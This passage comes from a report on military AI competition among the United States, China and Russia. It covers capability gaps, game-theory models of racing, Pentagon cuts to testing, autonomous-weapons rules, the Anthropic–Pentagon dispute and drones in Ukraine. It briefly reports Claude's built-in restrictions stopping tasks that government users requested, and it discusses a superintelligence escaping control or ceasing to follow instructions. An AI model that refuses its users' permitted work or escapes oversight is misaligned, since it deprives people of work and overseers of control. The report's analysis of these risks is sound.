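| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Time for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, to match an earlier closed one |
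| EconoTimes, 4 December 2026 | 11 to 12 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro's distance from the newest closed models |
| Caixin Global, April 2026 | 2.7% | Difference in score between each country's best model |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | How far the result depends on who can see the test |
| Axios, May 2026 | 6 to 12 months | One executive's estimate for the most dangerous cyber capabilities |

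Gaps in points change quickly because companies release models at different times. Before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026). Willison reported that the new model scored 55, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. American companies then released stronger models, and six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points. An American official who checked the index only in October would have thought China had almost caught up.

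The larger gap on private tests suggests that some developers tune their models to do well on public ones. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In an online discussion of the result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter objected that only the American government could run some of the tests and that a Chinese evaluator might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

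Amodei's estimate for cyberattacks also deserves some caution, since he wants Washington to tighten its chip controls. His company, Anthropic, has published results that suggest a smaller gap on at least one test. In September, its security researchers asked models to take full control of a program by exploiting its flaws. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%. The previous GLM model never succeeded.

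Across these measurements, the best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American models on the market. The measurements don't cover how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on its supply of chips, or whether its armed forces know how to use the models. The United States leads by more in investment than in scores. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. It also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

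### Why attention moved to China

In 2017 the warnings were mostly about weapons, and Russia looked dangerous in that field. Its state media were reporting work on military robots and on cruise missiles that could analyse radar signals and choose their own height, speed and direction. American officials also tended to name Russia and China together. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, the Pentagon said that competition with them, rather than terrorism, was now its main concern.

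The later warnings were about general-purpose AI models, which require chips, money and researchers. China had enough of all three to compete, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025, but Russia did not. The Pentagon had drawn a similar distinction in its 2022 strategy, calling Russia an "acute threat" and China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures its own progress.

Russia is therefore no longer in the frontier AI race, if it ever was, but it is still in the military one. It is using AI in drones in Ukraine, in a larger war than the United States or China has fought for decades. The 2026 debate about slowing down was about frontier AI, so Russia hardly came up.

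### The view from Beijing and Moscow

Chinese officials present their country as responding to the United States. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of using technological innovation "in pursuit of absolute military superiority". In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it urged major powers not to seek such superiority through AI. The order of events gives this view some support, since the Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017, three months before the State Council published its AI plan.

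American analysts see the same Chinese programmes as a threat. Probasco and colleagues found that many of the PLA's requests aimed to counter American strengths at sea and in space. Such tools would be useful both for seizing Taiwan and for defending China's coast against the US Navy. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the PLA's purchasing documents to argue for keeping American computing power out of China. Chinese officials cite such restrictions as evidence that Washington wants to hold their country down. This is a security dilemma unless one of the two governments does plan to attack. Analysts also disagree about whether China is trying to build superintelligence.

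Officials in Moscow usually complain about Western control of technology. At a conference in November 2023, Putin warned that the West must not have a monopoly on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. When Russian officials discuss military threats, they talk less about American AI itself than about weapons that AI could make more effective. In his 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence, Putin listed missile defences, non-nuclear precision weapons and attack drones among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces exist to counter.

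### Why Russia still matters

A war involving Russia could become catastrophic even if its AI models are poor, because of its nuclear arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had about 5,460 nuclear warheads, including retired ones, compared with about 5,180 for the United States and about 600 for China.

Being behind in AI might even make Russia's nuclear weapons more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. Suppose American software could use satellite images to track Russia's mobile missile launchers between hiding places, and American defences could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Russia's leaders might then fear losing their arsenal in a single attack. They could decide to launch as soon as their sensors reported an attack, without waiting to see whether it was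 real. They could also let machines make part of the decision, in case an attack killed the people in charge. Either choice would make a launch by mistake more likely.

Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries may be more willing to use risky forms of autonomy when they fear losing their ability to strike back. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic launch system because of this fear, and Russia inherited it. Russia would not need its own frontier model for such a system, because much of the software is older and simpler, and anyone with enough chips can download and run Kimi K3.

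There are good reasons to doubt that Russia would do this. It keeps some of its missiles on submarines, and an attacker would have to find nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. A president who worries about a malfunction or a coup also has a strong reason to make the decision himself. China has about a ninth as many warheads as Russia, so by this argument better American sensors may threaten China more, even though its AI is much stronger than Russia's.

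## Why would competition make a state accept risks it would refuse alone?

A state with no rival can hold back a dangerous technology until it knows how to make it safe. When there is a rival, waiting could let the rival finish first. A state that sees defeat as nearly as bad as a disaster may then take a risk it would otherwise refuse.

The United States took such a gamble during the Second World War. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay the atomic bomb for more calculations and tests. The bomb's designers thought this very unlikely, but some of them worried until after the first test in 1945. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) attribute the decision to proceed partly to uncertainty about Germany's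 progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when competition would make a state accept risks it would refuse alone. Their models make it easier to see which assumptions the argument needs, but they can't predict what a government will do.

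### The racing model

Much of the later work builds on a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
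- The winner's system is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds.

Enmity (e) is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway.

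Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win and expect s(1 − e). Or the laggard can snatch victory by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. It will leave the leader alone as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

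With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The laggard could still win by dropping its own safety below 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it expects from losing. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

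In all these cases, the more capable team wins and the other team never builds anything. The leader takes the risk only because the other team would take a bigger one. A larger lead makes the leader safer, which is also a common argument for keeping the United States ahead.

### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability matters more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

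| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is cannot tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. Contrary to the common summary, more information does not always mean more danger. When enmity and μ are both low, two teams can be safer knowing everything than knowing only their own strength.

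Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ and enmity both at 1 and full information, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and the importance of a small lead can vary. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are closely matched. The researchers found that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads are highly decisive.

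Openness also helps when competitors can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating on a slowdown becomes more tempting. Armstrong's model leaves out this benefit of openness because its teams choose once and cannot react, which makes it a poor guide for governments that could watch each other for years.

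### Dangerous laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Each state can wait, use a cautious version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

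The laggard waits until it has caught up if the two states are only moderately hostile or it has little chance of winning. If the two are bitter rivals and it is not far behind, it may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has a fair chance of winning now and expects to lose if it waits. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can compete with technology it understands better. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a smaller gap between two teams that know each other's strength never makes them safer.

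*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading state that fears a catastrophe may pause, and a trailing state that fears it less may see the pause as its chance to overtake. China, whose best models are some months behind the American ones, could be that trailing state if its government were hostile enough and worried little about losing control of AI.

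Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer does not always reduce the overall risk. Suppose a state uses a cautious version of a weapon, with a 2% chance of disaster, because the powerful version has a 20% chance. If engineers halve the danger of the powerful version, the state may switch to it, raising the risk from 2% to 10%. This is less of a worry when rivals already use their most dangerous systems, because they have nothing more dangerous to switch to.

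### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In Armstrong's model, the teams are already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would choose to speed up in the first place, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

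Each country picks either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, but loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. The table shows the results for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, where accelerating gains 1.6 before subtracting c.

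| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither talked.

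When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 6 by doing the same and 4.6 by accelerating. It will still accelerate if it expects the rival to. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. For a treaty to work in this game, each side mainly needs good evidence that the other is complying, whereas a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties harsh enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat.

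Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could also overwhelm the state that built it, so a larger military advantage implies a larger danger. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the advantage is enormous and the danger trivial. It does not settle whether racing is worth the risk, because that also depends on how likely an escape is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

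*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely loss of control would have to be to remove the temptation to cheat on a pause. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins, a gain of W, or loses control, a loss of R. Cheating is tempting only while the chance of losing control is below W/(W + R). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it reaches 50% only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

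The threshold in the post does not depend on how bad losing to China would be, because neither side loses if both pause. In RAND's model, someone always builds AGI, so states always have reason to fear coming second. A government that thinks superintelligence is inevitable will therefore find racing more tempting than one that thinks a pause could last.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. The threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the normal pace brings good returns in the meantime. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the countries have fewer future returns to lose and the problem turns back into a single choice, so cooperation should be easier to start while AGI still seems distant.

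### Does a greater danger stop the race?

These results suggest that governments will hold back if they are frightened enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear won't restrain them once a race is under way. A state that waits can still be harmed by its rival's mistakes. Because a disaster would be equally bad for the state whether it waited or raced, the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision, which depends only on the prize. Tan concludes that even a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the competitors.

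The last two rows of the RAND table show the same thing. Against an accelerating rival, a country does 1.6 better by accelerating too, whether c is 1 or 3. But this depends on c staying the same when a second country accelerates. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country that holds back reduces its own risk, even if its rival keeps accelerating. Tan also takes the rival's acceleration as given, although the rival may be accelerating only because it expects its opponent to do so.

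Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion because the companies in their model can respond to each other. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are stable. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable, and the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. They suggest that this may also apply to the United States and China. But states can sabotage each other, which the companies in the model cannot do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a US-China game in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other.

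Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why competitors go too fast: each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the harm its own speed might cause. Gan simulated three companies going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe when the companies race. A shared limit on research stretches it to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%.

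The 75% comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed much of the rest, so these figures are not forecasts. The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. The prize accounts for more of the extra danger than the shared harm does when the starting risk is 75%, but for somewhat less than half of it when the starting risk is 25%. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partly.

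### How well do the assumptions hold?

All these models assume that making AI safer slows its development. This is partly true, since chips that a company uses for safety research can't also train a stronger model. But an army also needs weapons that work, and haste can backfire. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and slow development. The assumption fits loss of control better than ordinary malfunctions, because a badly aligned system may perform very well until it stops following instructions.

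The models also depend on how much more the winner gets than the country that comes second. In the RAND example, if the country that comes second gets 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Even the smaller loss from disaster, 1, then turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Tan assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, the assumption that most favours racing.

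The winner might not take everything. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved military power only gradually, rivals could keep up by building their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other analysts' view that spies would soon erase any lead. So far, Chinese companies have followed American ones within months. That might change if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but nobody has evidence from such a period. Leaders who believe the winner would take everything may race even if they are wrong.

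Enmity of 1 is also an extreme case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. That preference makes a race safer in Armstrong's model, because the laggard takes less risk. But it can also make an agreement less attractive when the risk of disaster is low, because a state that races and loses has less to fear.

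An escaped superintelligence or a nuclear war might harm everyone, but most weapons accidents would not. If a disaster would harm only the country that caused it, the laggard has a reason to wait and let the leader take the risk. In the worked example with enmity of 1, if the laggard values the leader's failure at 0.5 instead of 0, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.3 to about 0.53. The case that competition leads to recklessness is therefore strongest for disasters that would harm everyone.

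Finally, most of the models assume that both sides estimate the danger equally. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if states race, based on surveys in which researchers disagree widely. They believe governments will find a pause more attractive as concern about AI grows, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which provide little information about what leaders in Washington and Beijing think. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so governments may also disagree about who is ahead.

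Disagreement about the danger can be enough to start a race. Suppose the forum post's 10% threshold applies, and one government puts the chance of losing control at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The more worried government would be willing to keep to a mutual pause, but the other would be tempted to cheat. Once the worried government realised this, it would have a reason to race too.

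## Are armed forces already putting speed ahead of caution?

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the American armed forces that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Game theorists assume that rivals will trade safety for speed, and Hegseth endorsed something very like that trade. A stronger test of the theory is whether armed forces have cut back on testing and review or left more to machines.

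### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth did not define "alignment." An AI researcher would read the sentence as accepting systems that do not always pursue what their users intend. But in a large bureaucracy the word often means agreement between offices, and the surrounding sentences are about how fast the Pentagon learns, so he may have meant only that commanders should not wait for everyone to agree. He puts speed first on either reading, but only the AI researcher's reading implies that he accepts machines that are harder to control.

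Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly seven flagship projects deploy their software and to report the results every month. One of the seven is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Under his orders, troops must get the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. He also asked for measures of how much people use the systems and how much the systems help missions, but the public text includes no request for a count of errors or accidents.

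He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. In a speech three days later he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

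It is hard to tell how much of this has happened, because the board could waive many tests or hardly any, and the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions. The 30-day target was probably too ambitious. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump was still telling officials in June to close the gap between publicly available models and those available to national security staff.

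### What the Pentagon has cut

In May 2025, before the strategy came out, Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them and the companies that make them. Hegseth said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and that much of the office's work was redundant and not required by law. Less than six months before the cuts, the office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

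The services still test their own weapons, and the law still requires independent testing before a major weapon goes into full production. But a staff half its former size cannot follow as many programmes. And a software update that reaches troops within 30 days involves no production decision, so the testing requirement does little to slow it.

In his June memorandum, Trump also withdrew President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. The guidance had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid and required risk assessments and human oversight for the most consequential permitted uses. Trump ordered replacement rules within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. He also required security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable. The net effect on safeguards depends on the new rules, and some of the policy will be in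 a classified annex.

Competition may not have caused either cut. Hegseth justified the first on grounds of efficiency, and in January he also attacked diversity programmes and "utopian idealism", which have nothing to do with China. An administration that disliked regulation might have made both cuts even without a rival. Trump mentioned rivals, writing that they used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he gave no examples.

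### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). This judgment can include deciding to launch a weapon that will pick its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

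The directive has three main requirements:

- Developers must test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it.

There are several ways around the senior review. Weapons that defend a base or ship against fast attacks under human supervision are exempt. Since 2023, so are some systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, although Congress must receive notice within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The directive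 does not cover cyber weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted. Because the directive is a department policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might in principle be able to waive parts of it.

Trump's June memorandum required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text appears to be public as of early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth soon after the memorandum to ask how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen.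 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Both senators were responding to the possibility that the update might weaken the rules, and there is no public evidence so far that it has.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Besides government rules, another possible safeguard is for a supplier to limit how the military uses its product. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

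In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either restriction, because once the military had a model, the company could not see users' prompts, change the model or shut it down.

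Pentagon officials objected to giving a company any say over military operations. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that was the offer, it would have been useless to a commander under missile attack.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category created for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth told military contractors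 to end all business with the company.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). OpenAI said its contract addressed the same two concerns, but Amodei told his staff the safety provisions were "safety theater". The racing models predict something similar when a cautious competitor has others close behind.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI. She found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

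On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on the second law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and held that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the label keeps Claude out of military systems.

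Both sides relied on the fact that nobody fully understands these models. Amodei gave it as a reason to limit their use, while two of the appeals judges, at a hearing in May, gave it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. They called the model "unpredictable" and a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models were so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, which would make 30 days very little time to check a new one.

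In the dispute, the Pentagon removed an explicit ban on a use that the model's maker considered unsafe, and other suppliers have now seen that insisting on such a ban can hurt a company. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon has put a language model in control of a weapon, or planned to. Directive 3000.09 applies whichever company supplies the software.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have spent years adapting their weapons to each other during the war. Pilots steer most of the small attack drones there by radio while watching live video. The enemy jams the radio, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and a small computer on the drone tracks the target's image and completes the attack without a signal. In 2025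 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

A person still chooses the target, so most analysts would not call this an autonomous weapon. But after the link fails, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian walks into view.

Both armies have experimented with more autonomy than this. Some drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukraine's security service said that during its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that year that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. People chose the target, and the software determined which drones in a small group would strike and when.

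Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. That would make it an autonomous weapon, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't show how often Russian troops use the drone that way.

Jamming can push armies towards autonomous drones, but they sometimes have another way to hit their targets. Russian units, and later Ukrainian ones, began flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre for ten kilometres or more. The enemy can't jam the fibre, and the pilot keeps control until impact.

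The war has made development faster. In 2024, researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that drone makers needed to update their software, sensors or radios every 6 to 12 weeks to keep up with countermeasures. Major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, according to Congress's auditors, though many of these are for ships and aircraft.

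In its defence review of June 2025, the British government set a three-month target for contracts to buy new commercial technology. The next month Hegseth reclassified small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and let colonels buy and test them without asking the Pentagon. Russia has made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots throughout the American forces. Its first operational units or staff should be ready by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). He has also tried to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

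These plans often run late. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds.

### The case for fielding quickly

People who want to move faster argue that the battlefield is the best test, because engineers at a test range cannot reproduce everything a clever enemy will try. Several American companies sent Ukraine drones that had done well enough at home, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that they were expensive, prone to faults and easily jammed. Ukrainian makers, who hear constantly from front-line units, could fix such problems in weeks. Hegseth wants the same for AI, with feedback from operators "within days not years".

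Delay can also kill. American Marines in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, while roadside bombs were destroying their lighter ones, but the Pentagon did not make the vehicles its top priority until May 2007. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Emil Michael, who says the Pentagon has historically under-deployed AI.

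The argument from feedback is strong for drones, because a pilot knows at once when a drone has missed. It is weaker for decision-support systems, because an analyst may never learn that the software labelled the wrong building if the people inside cannot report the error. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

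Feedback also reveals common faults sooner than rare ones. A model could work well for months against a weak enemy and then fail in the first hours of a crisis with a nuclear power, and no army can learn about such a failure by trial and error. Even for drones, the argument supports moving tests closer to the front, but not cutting the number of independent testers at the Pentagon.

### Thin evidence from China

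China's military has no comparable source of feedback because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The short deadlines in the PLA's purchasing requests suggest that it wants AI tools quickly, but the requests contain little about how carefully it tests them. New PLA regulations on testing equipment took effect in February 2022. State media said the regulations would make trials more like real combat, which could mean stricter testing, but outsiders have no good way to find out how well units follow them. The PLA newspaper's warning about models that flatter commanders shows that this problem has at least some official attention.

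Much of the evidence about the United States comes from judges, senators and reporters who could question the Pentagon in public. If the PLA halved the staff of a testing office, the rest of the world might never hear about it. The longer list of American cuts is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon is less careful than the PLA.

The secrecy could add to the pressure to hurry. Chinese officers can read Hegseth's view that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, but American officers cannot see how the PLA weighs the same risks, so they may assume it has reached the same conclusion.

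## How could military AI start or widen a war that nobody wanted?

A war that nobody wanted would probably begin with a small incident at a tense time. Military AI could make such incidents more common and give both governments less time to find out what had happened.

Suppose American and Chinese ships are shadowing each other near Taiwan when an American surveillance drone loses its radio link and drifts towards a Chinese destroyer. The destroyer's software labels it an attack drone. The officer on watch has 40 seconds to decide and has seen the software get hundreds of labels right, so he approves the shot. American software detects the missile and recommends jamming the destroyer's radar in case more follow. Chinese engineers have trained their system to treat jamming as the start of an attack and have never been able to test it against the real American system. It recommends firing at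 the jammers. Within minutes of the radio failure, officials in both capitals are looking at what looks like evidence that the other side has started a war.

Anyone in this chain could break it by waiting or phoning someone, but both take time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. American officials had planned to retaliate for such an attack, but President Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a deal the next day.

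AI could also draw great powers into a smaller war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this path into four steps: a small war starts, great powers back opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and nobody defuses it. They think small wars didn't lead to war between the superpowers during the Cold War partly because decisions took several hours, and partly because each superpower controlled its local allies only loosely and could disown what they did. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could weaken both protections. They think this is somewhat likely to raise the risk of a great-power war, but they don't estimate by how much.

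### Petrov and the Patriot crews

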